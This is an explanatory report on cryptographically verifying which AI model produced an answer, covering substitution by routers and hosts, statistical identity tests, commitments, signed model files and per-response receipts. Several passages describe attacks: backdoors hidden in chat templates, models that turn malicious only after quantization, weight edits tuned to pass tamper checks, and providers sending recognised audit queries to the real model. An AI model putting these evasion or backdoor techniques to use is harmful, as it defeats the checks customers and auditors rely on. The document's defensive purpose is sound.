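# Cryptographic verification of which AI model produced an output

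## What has to be proved, and why the output alone does not prove it

Cryptographic verification of AI outputs lets a customer check which model produced an answer without taking the supplier's word for it. Some techniques attach a signed record to every answer. Others rely on processors that report which software they have loaded, on mathematical proofs that a computation followed a published procedure, or on an auditor who repeats part of the work. These techniques differ widely in cost and maturity, but they all address the same difficulty, which is that an answer alone does not prove which model produced it.

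A developer is building an assistant and picks DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has released the model's weights for anyone to run. Weights are numbers set during training, often billions of them, and together with the model's structure they determine what it computes. A toy model with one weight might compute y = w × x, and changing w from 2.0 to 2.1 would change nearly every answer. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful"), and generates its output one token at a time. After "The sky is", it might assign "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "grey" 0.1, and a sampling rule then picks one token. The same question asked twice may therefore get differently worded answers even when the model is running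 correctly.

The developer has no suitable hardware, so the request goes to a router, a service that passes it on to one of many hosts. A request can also pass through more than one intermediary. On 16 November 2026, Hugging Face, the site where every major open model appears, switched the language-model requests it handles to the router OpenRouter, which chooses among more than 80 hosts (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, 2026). Unless the customer overrides it, OpenRouter chooses based on measured price, throughput, latency and reliability (OpenRouter, *Provider Routing*). The host runs the model on its own machines and the answer travels back up the chain. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the platform's traffic at 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November.

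The developer receives text and a few metadata fields. One field holds a model name, but the router fills it in, as the developer guide *Provider routing / fallback* notes. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a router can also rewrite the prompt and settings before forwarding them, and that it chooses the machine they go to. The developer sees none of these steps.

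### The parts of the claim

"Model M produced output Y" combines at least eight separate claims. The most obvious is about which weights were used, and a product name may not identify them because a firm may put out several releases under the same name. Another is about the number format in which the host stores the weights, typically with 16, 8 or 4 bits per number. Using fewer bits (quantization) saves memory and money but can change the output. A third is about any hidden prompt, a block of instructions placed before the customer's question that the customer never sees. A fourth is about the sampling rule, which determines how the next token is picked. For example, the rule may always take the most likely token, or draw one at random with a spread that depends on a setting called temperature.

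Those four things fix a model version. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving inference, uses a longer list that adds the tokenizer, the conversation templates and the stopping rules. What a published commitment to a version has to include is a separate subject. The other four things tie the version to an event: the input as it reached the model, the output as it left, the time, and the party responsible for the result. The time matters because the same address may serve something else next week. The responsible party matters because an application builder, a router and a host all handled the text, and each can truthfully deny doing the others' work.

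### How the claim can be false, and who gains

Song lists the ways a provider that holds the full weights can save money by cheating. The list below also includes cheating that happens elsewhere in the chain.

| What happens | Part of the claim that fails | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller, older or distilled model answers | Weights | The host, or a router that bills for the dearer model |
| The host quantizes the weights or its stored working data | Number format | The host, in memory and computing time |
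| The host skips layers, or accepts a small draft model's tokens unchecked | The computation itself | The host |
| Someone swaps the hidden prompt or cuts the reasoning budget | Hidden prompt, settings | The host, through shorter runs; a router or application builder that wants to steer answers |
| The host drops earlier parts of a long conversation | Input | The host |
| The customer gets a stored answer to an earlier, similar request | Time, sometimes input | Whoever stored it, since no inference takes place |
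| An intermediary edits the request or the answer | Input or output | The intermediary, or an attacker who controls it |
| The customer edits a genuine answer afterwards | Output | The customer, in a complaint against a supplier |

The motive for the first row can be financial. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that OpenRouter's input prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-9B to $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. A reseller that billed for Claude Opus 4.6 but served Qwen3.5-9B would keep about 99% of the input fee. Not every false claim is fraud, though. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a busy provider may reroute requests to a less loaded variant simply to keep the service running.

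It is harder to say how often substitution happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to OpenAI's, Google's and DeepSeek's models. Of 24 endpoints (addresses at which a service offers one model), 11 failed a test that matches a model's characteristic style of answering. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers. The paper does not call these results proof of substitution. A match with another model supports that finding, but a drop in accuracy does not identify its cause. Three resellers, picked partly for their popularity, are also a poor basis for estimating how common substitution is across the whole market.

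### Hashes, commitments, signatures and Merkle trees

Most of the remedies combine four cryptographic tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, maps "hello" to a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" to one that begins 185f8db3. Even a weights file of several hundred gigabytes has a fingerprint of only 64 characters, and nobody knows a feasible way to build a second file with the same fingerprint.

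A commitment binds its maker to some data before anyone else sees it. To commit to a sealed bid of 700, for example, a bidder publishes the hash of "700" followed by a long random string. When the auction closes, she reveals both so that anyone can recompute the hash. She cannot switch to 650, and her rivals cannot find the bid early by hashing every plausible number, because they don't know the random string. A company can commit to secret model weights in much the same way.

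A digital signature uses two keys. The host signs a message with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the host signs "DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 42 at 10:15" and a router changes 42 to 43, the check fails.

A Merkle tree summarizes a large collection in a single hash, called the root. To build one for four logged answers, A to D, you hash each answer, hash the results for A and B together, do the same for C and D, and hash those two values together to get the root. Someone who keeps only the root can later confirm that C belongs to the collection if they are given C, the hash of D, and the combined hash for A and B. For a collection of a million answers, the same check needs about 20 hashes in addition to the answer itself.

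None of this proves which model ran. A host can publish the hash of the right weights file and load a different one, and it can sign a false statement. Song therefore dismisses a signed receipt alone as "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That is slightly too harsh, because a signature establishes who asserted what, which can help in a dispute. But other evidence is needed to show that the assertion matches what the machine ran.

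### What a benchmark gap can establish

A customer might hope to judge the model by its answers instead. OpenRouter runs two tests against the hosts that carry its traffic. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and τ²-Bench Airline has the model deal with simulated airline customers by calling software tools. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, copied the results of 7 September 2026 for one release of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which all the hosts nominally serve from the same weights. A selection, with the number format each host declares:

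| Host | GPQA Diamond | τ²-Bench Airline | Declared format |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (the developer) | 90.2% | 81.3% | none |
| SiliconFlow | 90.0% | 75.4% | 8-bit |
| Reka AI | 89.1% | 75.4% | 4-bit |
| Sail Research | 70.8% | 75.2% | 4-bit |
| OpenInference | 70.5% | 70.8% | 8-bit |
| DigitalOcean | 75.3% | 58.4% | none |

DigitalOcean trails the developer by 15 points on one test and 23 on the other, a difference that matters to anyone building on it. A cheaper model or harsher quantization could explain the gap, but the table gives little support for quantization, since the 4-bit hosts are spread across the range and the lowest GPQA score belongs to an 8-bit host. The host's software or settings could also be responsible. Moustafa found that some hosts' software fails to recognise a model's tool calls and returns them as plain text, which would sharply lower a tool-calling score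 even with the correct weights. He also found that most hosts apply the customer's setting for how long the model should reason, but that DigitalOcean and three others do not. The other three still scored between 85.5% and 89.0% on GPQA, so this can't fully explain DigitalOcean's results. On a different model, GLM 5.3 Flash, DigitalOcean scored 89.6% on GPQA, higher than the 87.0% scored by the model's own developer.

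So the cause of the gap is still unclear. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page describes a score as depending on both the model and the provider running it, and Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instabilities at API providers as the biggest source of error in evaluations.

A good benchmark score does little to prove that the claimed model produced the output. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. They also trained classifiers to distinguish original models' text from that of quantized copies, but accuracy stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Asking the models to identify themselves worked no better. They gave at most their family name correctly, answered reliably about their size or precision less than 5% of the time, and often gave a false identity when a hidden prompt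 supplied one.

### Statistical tests of model identity

A single answer is weak evidence because two different models can write the same one. The models differ in how often they write it, so serious black-box tests, which use only the text a service returns, compare many answers. Most current tests build on *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024). The auditor sends the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from one source.

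The comparison needs a measure of similarity, k. Gao and colleagues line up two answers and count the positions where the tokens agree: "the cat sat down" and "the cat lay down" agree in three places out of four. With x and x′ drawn from the trusted model P, and y and y′ from the suspect service Q, the distance between the piles is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

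The distance is positive if answers resemble their own pile more than the other pile. To judge whether it is large enough to matter, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recompute the distance, and repeat perhaps a thousand times. The service fails if its real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. With 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and 50 tokens per answer, the test had a median power (the chance of flagging a real change) of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

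Cai and colleagues then tried the test on a simulated provider that cheats only some of the time. They mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from the models' 8-bit quantized versions, raised the 8-bit share in steps of 20 percentage points, and ran 100 simulated audits at each step. At a 20% share, the test's power was about 5%, the same rate at which it wrongly flags an honest service. On smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the quantized version.

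The collapse is so steep because the signal shrinks with the square of the substituted fraction. If a fraction ε of the answers comes from a substitute R, the suspect service's distribution is (1 − ε)P + εR, and the expression above gives a squared distance of ε² × MMD²(P, R). At 20% substitution, the signal is 4% of what full substitution would produce, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it.

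### Tests designed for partial substitution

Later designs look for individual odd answers instead of a shift in the average. The most careful treatment so far is by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*. They start from the fact that honest hosts differ: each may choose its own temperature, penalise repetition, or add a default prompt. These habits shift a whole batch of answers together, while a substitute adds single answers that the claimed model would hardly have written. So the test runs the claimed model over each answer and computes

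$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}},$$

where $s_t$ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ is the surprisal one would expect at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. It picks the temperature that centres the batch's scores on zero, which absorbs most of the honest variation, and counts the answers with z above 3. The threshold comes from running the same procedure on the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the most lenient.

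The false-alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9% on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints. Under the same calibration, Gao and colleagues' test and a second older one had zero power against 10% substitution. For a service that claims to run Qwen3.8-27B, an audit of 200 requests had the following power:

| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family), short answers | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
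| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (a sibling), short answers | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (the previous release, from an outside host), short answers | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (from its developer's platform), long answers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

This is a large improvement, but the test is still weak when only a few answers are substituted. For the short answers, the threshold was seven odd answers out of 200. At 10% substitution, about 20 answers come from the substitute, and more than a third of them must look odd to reach the threshold. At 5%, about ten do, and most of them must look odd. At 2%, only four do, which is too few unless some honest answers also look odd. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude and GPT.

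Sending more queries makes substitution easier to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tests services by asking for random digits and strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. It shows that, under favourable conditions, the number of queries needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the substituted share. For pairs of models that differ enough to tell apart, the test detected 30% substitution with an average power of 0.85. However an audit is designed, it can detect a substitute only if the substitute answers at least one of its queries. If a host swaps the model on 1% of requests, the auditor needs 299 queries for a 95% chance of receiving even one substituted answer. At 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000.

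Fang and colleagues test for model substitution using obscure numerical facts that a model recalls consistently, whether correctly or not. They need only a trusted official endpoint for comparison. When the model was fully replaced, they detected all 155 swaps to a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. When only some of the traffic was substituted, reaching 95% detection required a substituted share of 15–34% for budget models and 22–55% for models in the same price class.

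A provider that recognises the test questions can also cheat the audit by sending them to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. Cai and colleagues count this among the practical attacks. Fang and colleagues generate fresh, ordinary-looking questions that are harder to recognise, but they claim no cryptographic security against a provider that still recognises them. Fingerprints of a model's internal activations are stronger evidence, but they require the supplier's cooperation.

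A positive result can have causes other than a swapped model. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one host in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones, although the host served the right model and disclosed in its documentation that it adds its own system prompt. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints but did not determine the causes. Miao and colleagues' test compares how often services pick each option when told to choose a letter, number or colour. They accept that nobody can distinguish a swapped model from an added search tool or a change elsewhere in the serving software from text alone.

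Even a correct finding of substitution covers an endpoint over a period and doesn't show which answers were affected. If a tenth of the traffic went to a cheaper model, a customer complaining about one answer knows only that there is about a one in ten chance that the cheaper model wrote it. And when a request passes through both a router and a host, as the developer's did, either could have switched the model, and the text would be the same either way.

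## Fixing exactly which model version is meant

A customer can show that someone switched the model only if the supplier recorded in advance which model it promised. The first practical step is therefore for the supplier to publish a commitment to the model version before anyone disputes an output. Otherwise, the supplier can wait for a complaint and then pick whichever version best fits the disputed output.

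### What the commitment has to cover

The commitment should include everything that can change the output. If it omits a component, the supplier can change that component and the commitment will still match.

| Component | What can go wrong if the commitment omits it |
|---|---|
| Weights | A smaller or older model answers under the same name |
| Number format | The host loads the right 16-bit file and converts it to 8 bits in memory, so the file's hash still matches |
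| Tokenizer | The same text reaches the model as different tokens, which can lower quality and change a bill based on token counts |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) | The host attaches one to the correct weights and gets different behaviour |
| Hidden prompt and conversation template | Someone adds instructions that steer the answers |
| Sampling rule | The host makes answers more random or cuts them short, and a checker cannot tell whether a token was a legitimate draw |
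| Serving software | An update breaks tool calls or ignores the customer's reasoning setting |

The template, which turns a conversation into the single text the model reads, is easy to overlook. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite earlier research in which attackers hid a backdoor in the template and left the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights would still have matched. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes it as common practice to sign only some of a model's files, often leaving out templates and configuration.

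No single company controls all seven components. The developer trains the weights, the host usually picks the number format and serving software, and the application builder writes a hidden prompt. Each can commit to its own part. An intermediary may also add text to individual requests, and no commitment can list that text ahead of time. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for attaching signed records to API traffic, therefore allows a separate hash of the request as the service executed it, after any rewriting.

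The components also change at different speeds. A hidden prompt may change weekly, while the weights stay the same for months. Song handles this with an identifier built from separate parts:

$$\text{model\_id} = H(\text{salt},\, C_W,\, C_{\text{raw}},\, C_{\text{cfg}})$$

Here H is a hash function and the salt is a random string. $C_W$ commits to the weights in the form the proofs use, and to the tokenizer and other stable tables. $C_{\text{raw}}$ commits to the exact bits the provider deploys, and $C_{\text{cfg}}$ to the hidden prompts, templates and sampling settings. When a prompt changes, the provider recomputes only $C_{\text{cfg}}$ and keeps the weight commitment, which took 655 seconds to build for a 4-billion-parameter model. The identifier still changes, without showing which part changed.

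### Open weights and closed weights

A plain hash is enough to identify open weights. Anyone can download DeepSeek's files and recompute the hash, so a customer, a host and an expert witness can agree on which files "the released weights" refers to without trusting one another.

A supplier that keeps its weights private can still publish a plain hash, but outsiders could then use it to check a leaked copy of the weights or a guess at a short hidden prompt. Adding a secret random salt before hashing prevents this. The salt also lets a reseller hide that it has renamed someone else's open model, because the salted commitment doesn't match the public file's hash.

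*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) shows how customers could use such a commitment. The provider publishes a hash of its secret weights, and each answer comes with a proof that the customer checks against that hash. But *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that this kind of proof ties the answer to whatever weights the provider committed to, not to any outside reference model. The commitment prevents the provider from switching models later, but if the provider commits to a cheap model on the first day and sells it under an expensive model's name, every later check will still pass.

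Matching the label to the model takes further evidence. If the host and the developer are different companies, the developer can sign the host's commitment. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can receive the weights and the salt and recompute the commitment. The supplier can also publish test results for the committed version, although Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, warn against treating the two kinds of evidence as interchangeable, because a good score does not establish identity and quality cannot be inferred from a commitment.

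When a developer serves its own closed model, the developer alone decides which model the label refers to. A commitment can then guarantee only that the model stays the same. That is still useful to a hospital that tested a model in June and mainly wants to know that it is getting the same one in December.

### Names that move and routers that choose

Many product names are aliases that point to one version now and another after the next update. Suppose Acme agrees in a contract to supply "Acme Large", then replaces the weights in September. Acme has still met the contract, but the customer's tests from August no longer apply. To prevent this, Acme can commit to each version separately and sign a dated table that links the name to each commitment. A customer who needs stability can put a specific commitment in the contract, while one who wants the newest model can refer to the table instead.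 Old and new versions may run side by side for a few hours during an update, so either the table has to allow overlaps or each answer has to carry the commitment of the version that produced it.

Specifying the version is harder when a router chooses among models. Song counts routing to a cheaper model under load as substitution, but some customers knowingly buy a service that chooses for them. The router could sign a list of permitted versions. But if the list includes a strong model and a cheap one, the router could always pick the cheap one without violating it. Committing to the selection rule helps only when outsiders can recompute the choice, and they usually can't if it depends on prices or load at that moment. The practical solution is for each answer to identify the version that produced it.

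Even then, one answer may involve several models. Other models may summarize the main model's reasoning, screen the request or shorten a long conversation. In Song's design, each of these models needs its own identifier, and the first version of the proof system excludes their output.

### One model, three hashes

Many hosts and users convert a developer's released file before running it, or download someone else's conversion. For example, one publisher on Hugging Face offers 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. They are in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

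Imagine that the model had only three weights, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.70. A simple quantizer stores a shared scale and a whole number (a code) for each weight, and the program multiplies them to get the weight back:

| File | What it stores | Weights the program uses | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | The three numbers, almost exactly | 0.31, −0.12, 0.70 | A |
| 8-bit | Scale 0.00551; codes 56, −22, 127 | 0.309, −0.121, 0.700 | B |
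| 4-bit | Scale 0.1; codes 3, −1, 7 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 | C |

The weights are similar, but the three hashes look unrelated. Comparing hashes shows only whether two files are identical, not how similar they are.

If the host serves the 4-bit file, the contract should name C. Naming A would put the host in breach from the first day, or leave the parties arguing over whether C counts as the same model. The customer should also test C, since Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which a model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously only after quantization. The contract should also list A and the conversion recipe, so that others can check where C came from. It should state the number format used while the model runs, because some serving software converts weights as it loads them.

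Checking that C came from A is difficult. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, and none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it under known conditions. They then tried to rebuild the 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B using only what the publisher's model card disclosed, and reproduced none of them exactly. The card left out which parts of the model the publisher had kept at higher precision. When they added that information, they reproduced all 23 on an x86 processor.

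On an ARM processor, the default build with the same recipe matched only 193 of the 335 tensors (arrays of weights) in a 4-bit file. The compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds slightly differently. Turning this off made all 335 match. Liu and Tsai measured the loss in quality on only one model, where it was 0.06%, too small to distinguish from zero. The calibration data caused more trouble. The publisher had run the model on sample text and recorded statistics to decide which weights to store most accurately. Liu and Tsai repeated this with the same text and got slightly different statistics, which changed 141 of the 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the statistics file itself, along with its hash.

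So a failed rebuild does not prove tampering, and someone who wants to tamper can exploit this. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and Tsai altered the numbers for a single token until the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". Each change was small enough to pass the statistical checks they had designed to distinguish tampering from harmless rounding differences. An exact rebuild would catch these changes, but signing C would not, because a dishonest converter can sign the altered file.

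The conversion can also run inside protected hardware, where the processor signs a statement linking the original model to the converted one. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that covers quantization and fine-tuning and adds less than 11% overhead to common operations.

Research systems differ in which version of the model they commit to. Song's system commits to the deployed bits, while *IMMACULATE* (Guo et al., 2026) has the provider commit to the full-precision model it claims to serve. Wang's system converts every weight to an integer so that the proof can handle it, and the converted model is another version with its own hash. A customer who receives a commitment has to ask which version it covers.

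### Signatures on model files

Publishers already sign model files, mostly using OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the publisher lists all the model's files with a hash for each, signs the list, and stores the signature in a separate file. The user recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the list. The list can include the tokenizer and configuration as well as the weights. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, suggests combining the hashes into one root hash. A contract could then identify the model by that single value.

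Publishers can sign with an ordinary certificate or with Sigstore, an open-source service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity such as an email address. With Sigstore, they have no long-lived private key that an attacker could steal.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In its example, Meta's Llama 3.1, the signature confirms which files NVIDIA published, but not whether they match Meta's own release. IBM began signing its open Granite models with version 4.0. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives instructions for checking the signatures, but still calls signing "an experimental feature". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes Google's prototype for automatically signing models on Kaggle, its model-sharing site.

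Adoption beyond these companies seems limited. The abstract of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), a June talk at the DevConf.CZ conference, says that companies routinely sign the software packages they deploy but "almost never" AI models, though this is the speaker's impression rather than a count. Tools for checking signatures exist. For example, *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces one from Sigstore for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

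A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the publisher signed them. CoSAI limits the guarantee to the time between signing and checking, and advises checking just before the model loads. It also says that anyone who quantizes or fine-tunes a model must sign the result again, because the original signature no longer matches. Customers of a hosted service get no such assurance, because they never see the files. As with a published hash, the host can check the signature and then load something else, or load the signed files and add its own hidden prompt. To rule this out, the customer needs evidence from the running machine, such as a hash of the weights that a protected processor computes as it loads them.

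### Why commitments need a public record

A supplier could also show different commitments to different customers. Suppose Acme gives a hospital a commitment to its large model and a bank a commitment to a cheaper one, both under the name "Acme Large". Each customer checks its answers against its own commitment, and every check passes. Acme could also give an independent tester a commitment to a model that few customers receive, and the published scores would then be for that model.

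With open weights, the hospital and the bank could compare hashes and notice the difference. Salted commitments make this harder, because two commitments to the same model look unrelated if Acme used a fresh salt for each. Acme could say that the commitments differed only because of the salts, and the customers could not tell whether that was true.

Acme can fix this by publishing its dated table of names and commitments in one public place and having all customers take the values from there. If the table is an append-only log, anyone who reads it can see a second, conflicting entry for the same name and date, and Acme cannot quietly backdate a commitment after a complaint.

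Part of this already exists for files. In the Kaggle prototype, every signature went into Sigstore's public log. But OMS does not require logging, and it also accepts ordinary certificates, which IBM has used since Granite 5.0. Signing with a certificate does not by itself create a public log entry, so a publisher could sign two sets of files under one name and show each to a different customer. A log of file signatures also does not record which version a service was running under a given name on a given day. To record that, the service has to log its own table and every change to it.

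## Signing and logging each response

A public table of names and commitments shows which model version a supplier promised on a given day, but not which version produced a particular answer. To show that, the supplier can attach a signed receipt to each response, stating that a named version gave this output to this input. Few services do this. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving programs on 29 April 2026 and found no portable record of individual answers on any of them. Several do return some of the information such a record would contain. For example, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Amazon's services report which service tier handled a request, and OpenRouter reports which model answered when its first choice failed. But these are ordinary metadata fields, so a router can rewrite them and a customer can make them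 up.

### What a receipt contains

A receipt has to hold up when the developer, the router and the host disagree. Each field closes off a particular way out:

| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the model version | After a complaint, the supplier picks whichever version best fits the answer |
| Hash of the input | Someone pairs a genuine answer with a different question |
| Hash of the output | A router or the customer edits the answer afterwards |
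| Client nonce (a random string that the customer sends with the request) | A router passes off an old receipt as a new one |
| Time | The parties argue about which entry in the supplier's dated table applied |
| Unique receipt number | Someone uses one receipt as evidence for two requests |
| Hash of the previous supplier's receipt | A router swaps in another host's answer, or blames the host for its own edits |
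| Signer's name, key and signature | The signer denies having made the statement |

The nonce stops a router from passing off an old receipt as new, because the old receipt contains a different nonce and the router cannot sign for the host. It does not stop the host from signing a fresh receipt for a stored answer. Song relies on nonces to rule out stored answers as well, but in that design each answer comes with a proof of the computation, not just a signature.

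*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) specifies a receipt with 16 required fields and two optional ones, one of which is the nonce. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. AIR's model hash can cover the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights. However, an AIR receipt doesn't identify the full model version, because it has no field for the sampling settings and no separate hash for a hidden prompt. Tsyrulnikov leaves both to a possible later version. *Inference Receipts* (2026), a design from the company Invariant Systems, includes the sampling settings.

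The two sides also have to hash exactly the same bytes. Two programs may write the same request with different spacing or field order, which changes the hash, so *AEX* converts every request to a standard form first. Gateways often add harmless fields such as tracking numbers, so the customer can choose which fields the hash covers. When the customer lists the fields to include, the hash also accounts for any that are absent, so a router can't add unnoticed a temperature setting that the customer left blank.

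Most chat services send an answer in small chunks while the model is still writing. *AEX* links the chunks in a hash chain so that the supplier does not have to sign each one. If $C_i$ is the i-th chunk, then

$$h_i = H(i, C_i), \qquad c_i = H(c_{i-1}, h_i).$$

The starting value $c_0$ comes from the hash of the request, and the supplier signs the last value, $c_n$. Removing, inserting or swapping a chunk changes $c_n$. If the connection drops before the signature arrives, the customer cannot verify any of the response, so the supplier may also sign a few intermediate values. Checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds in the *AEX* prototype, although the test used a single machine and a simulated model.

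### Receipts from several suppliers

Suppose the developer's router adds a safety instruction to the question, the host answers, and the router then removes a phone number from the answer. Under *AEX*, the router signs a statement that request q became q′, the host signs that q′ produced answer a, and the router signs that a became a′. The developer has only q and a′ but can check that the hashes in these statements link the two, without seeing q′ or a. If a′ contains an error, the host can later reveal a, and anyone can check whether it contained the same error.

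The chain shows that the router signed for its edits, but not whether the edits were reasonable. A router can also leave out the host's receipt and sign for the whole exchange itself, so the developer has only the router's claim about what the host did. *AEX* lets a customer require a receipt, in which case a service that cannot supply one must return an error instead of an unsigned answer. The customer still has to check that the receipt includes the host's.

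Answers often depend on tools such as web search, but they can also describe searches that never took place. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call. If the answer mentions five results but the receipt records three, the check fails. The software also keeps a list of all the session's receipts, which exposes calls that the model invented or left out. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an AI agent's request signs the receipt instead. That service usually has less reason than the agent's operator to misreport what the agent did.

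### Keys, revocation and trusted time

Anyone who controls the signing key can produce valid receipts for answers that no model gave. A supplier should therefore keep the key in hardware that never releases it, and have the signing service compute the hashes itself instead of signing whatever another program sends. Tsyrulnikov adds that the key should sign receipts and nothing else. Otherwise someone could present a signature made for another protocol as a receipt.

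Customers need the matching public key. *AEX* has each signer publish its keys at a fixed address on its own website and keep old keys available after replacing them. Customers also need a list of signers they accept, because a fraudulent reseller can publish keys too. They should save a copy of each key in case the signer takes the page down.

Revocation is difficult because whoever holds the key chooses the time inside a receipt, so that time can't prove when the receipt was signed. If a thief copies a host's key on 10 March, the host can announce the theft and revoke the key, but the thief can still sign a receipt and date it January. The host could also invent a theft to disown an embarrassing receipt that really does date from January.

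A trusted timestamp resolves this. The customer sends a hash of the receipt to an independent timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. A receipt with a timestamp from 9 March must have existed before the theft, so revocation does not affect it, while a receipt without a timestamp becomes suspect. Timestamps also help with ordinary expiry. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026) that a signature may stop verifying after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid.

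A timestamp proves only that the receipt existed by the stated time. The nonce shows the customer that the receipt was made after they picked the random string, but an auditor who arrives a year later cannot tell when the customer picked it. To give the auditor similar evidence, the signer can include a public value that nobody could have predicted before it was published, such as the latest root of a public log.

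### Proof without the supplier's cooperation

The developer may want evidence even when neither the router nor the host signs anything. A saved copy of the encrypted web session would not prove to a third party what the server sent, because TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, authenticates data only for the two ends of the connection. The server proves its identity with a signature at the start, after which both sides share the same secret keys. The server uses these keys to attach a check value to each piece of data, so the developer could change "42" to "43" and compute a valid check value herself. *DECO* (2019), a design for proving where web data came from, starts from this problem. *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), published by TLSNotary, which develops an open-source tool for such proofs, calls a saved session exactly as convincing as a screenshot.

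A notarised session adds a witness, the notary, who takes part while the connection is open. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the older one, the customer and the notary use multi-party computation (MPC) to run the customer's side of the TLS connection together, with neither holding the full keys. The customer can't forge the server's data without the notary's help, and the notary never sees the text. In proxy mode, the notary forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. Afterwards, the customer gives a zero-knowledge proof that the copied traffic belongs to a real session with that server. Proxy mode is faster, but it fails if an attacker can redirect the notary's connection to a fake server.

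Either way, the notary signs a statement about the session, and the customer chooses which parts to reveal. She can show the prompt, the answer and the model name while hiding her password for the service. The benchmarks in TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), for a request of 1 kilobyte and a response of 2 kilobytes (roughly 300 words), give these average times:

| Connection | MPC | Proxy |
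|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

MPC is slow mainly because the customer must first upload about 30 megabytes of cryptographic material, which takes about 52 seconds on a 5-megabit connection. Long answers add less time than one might expect. With a 51-kilobyte response, proxy mode took 2.6 seconds in an ordinary program and 7.3 seconds in a browser. These delays are acceptable for an occasional audit or an important answer, but a service that handles thousands of requests a minute could hardly notarise all of them.

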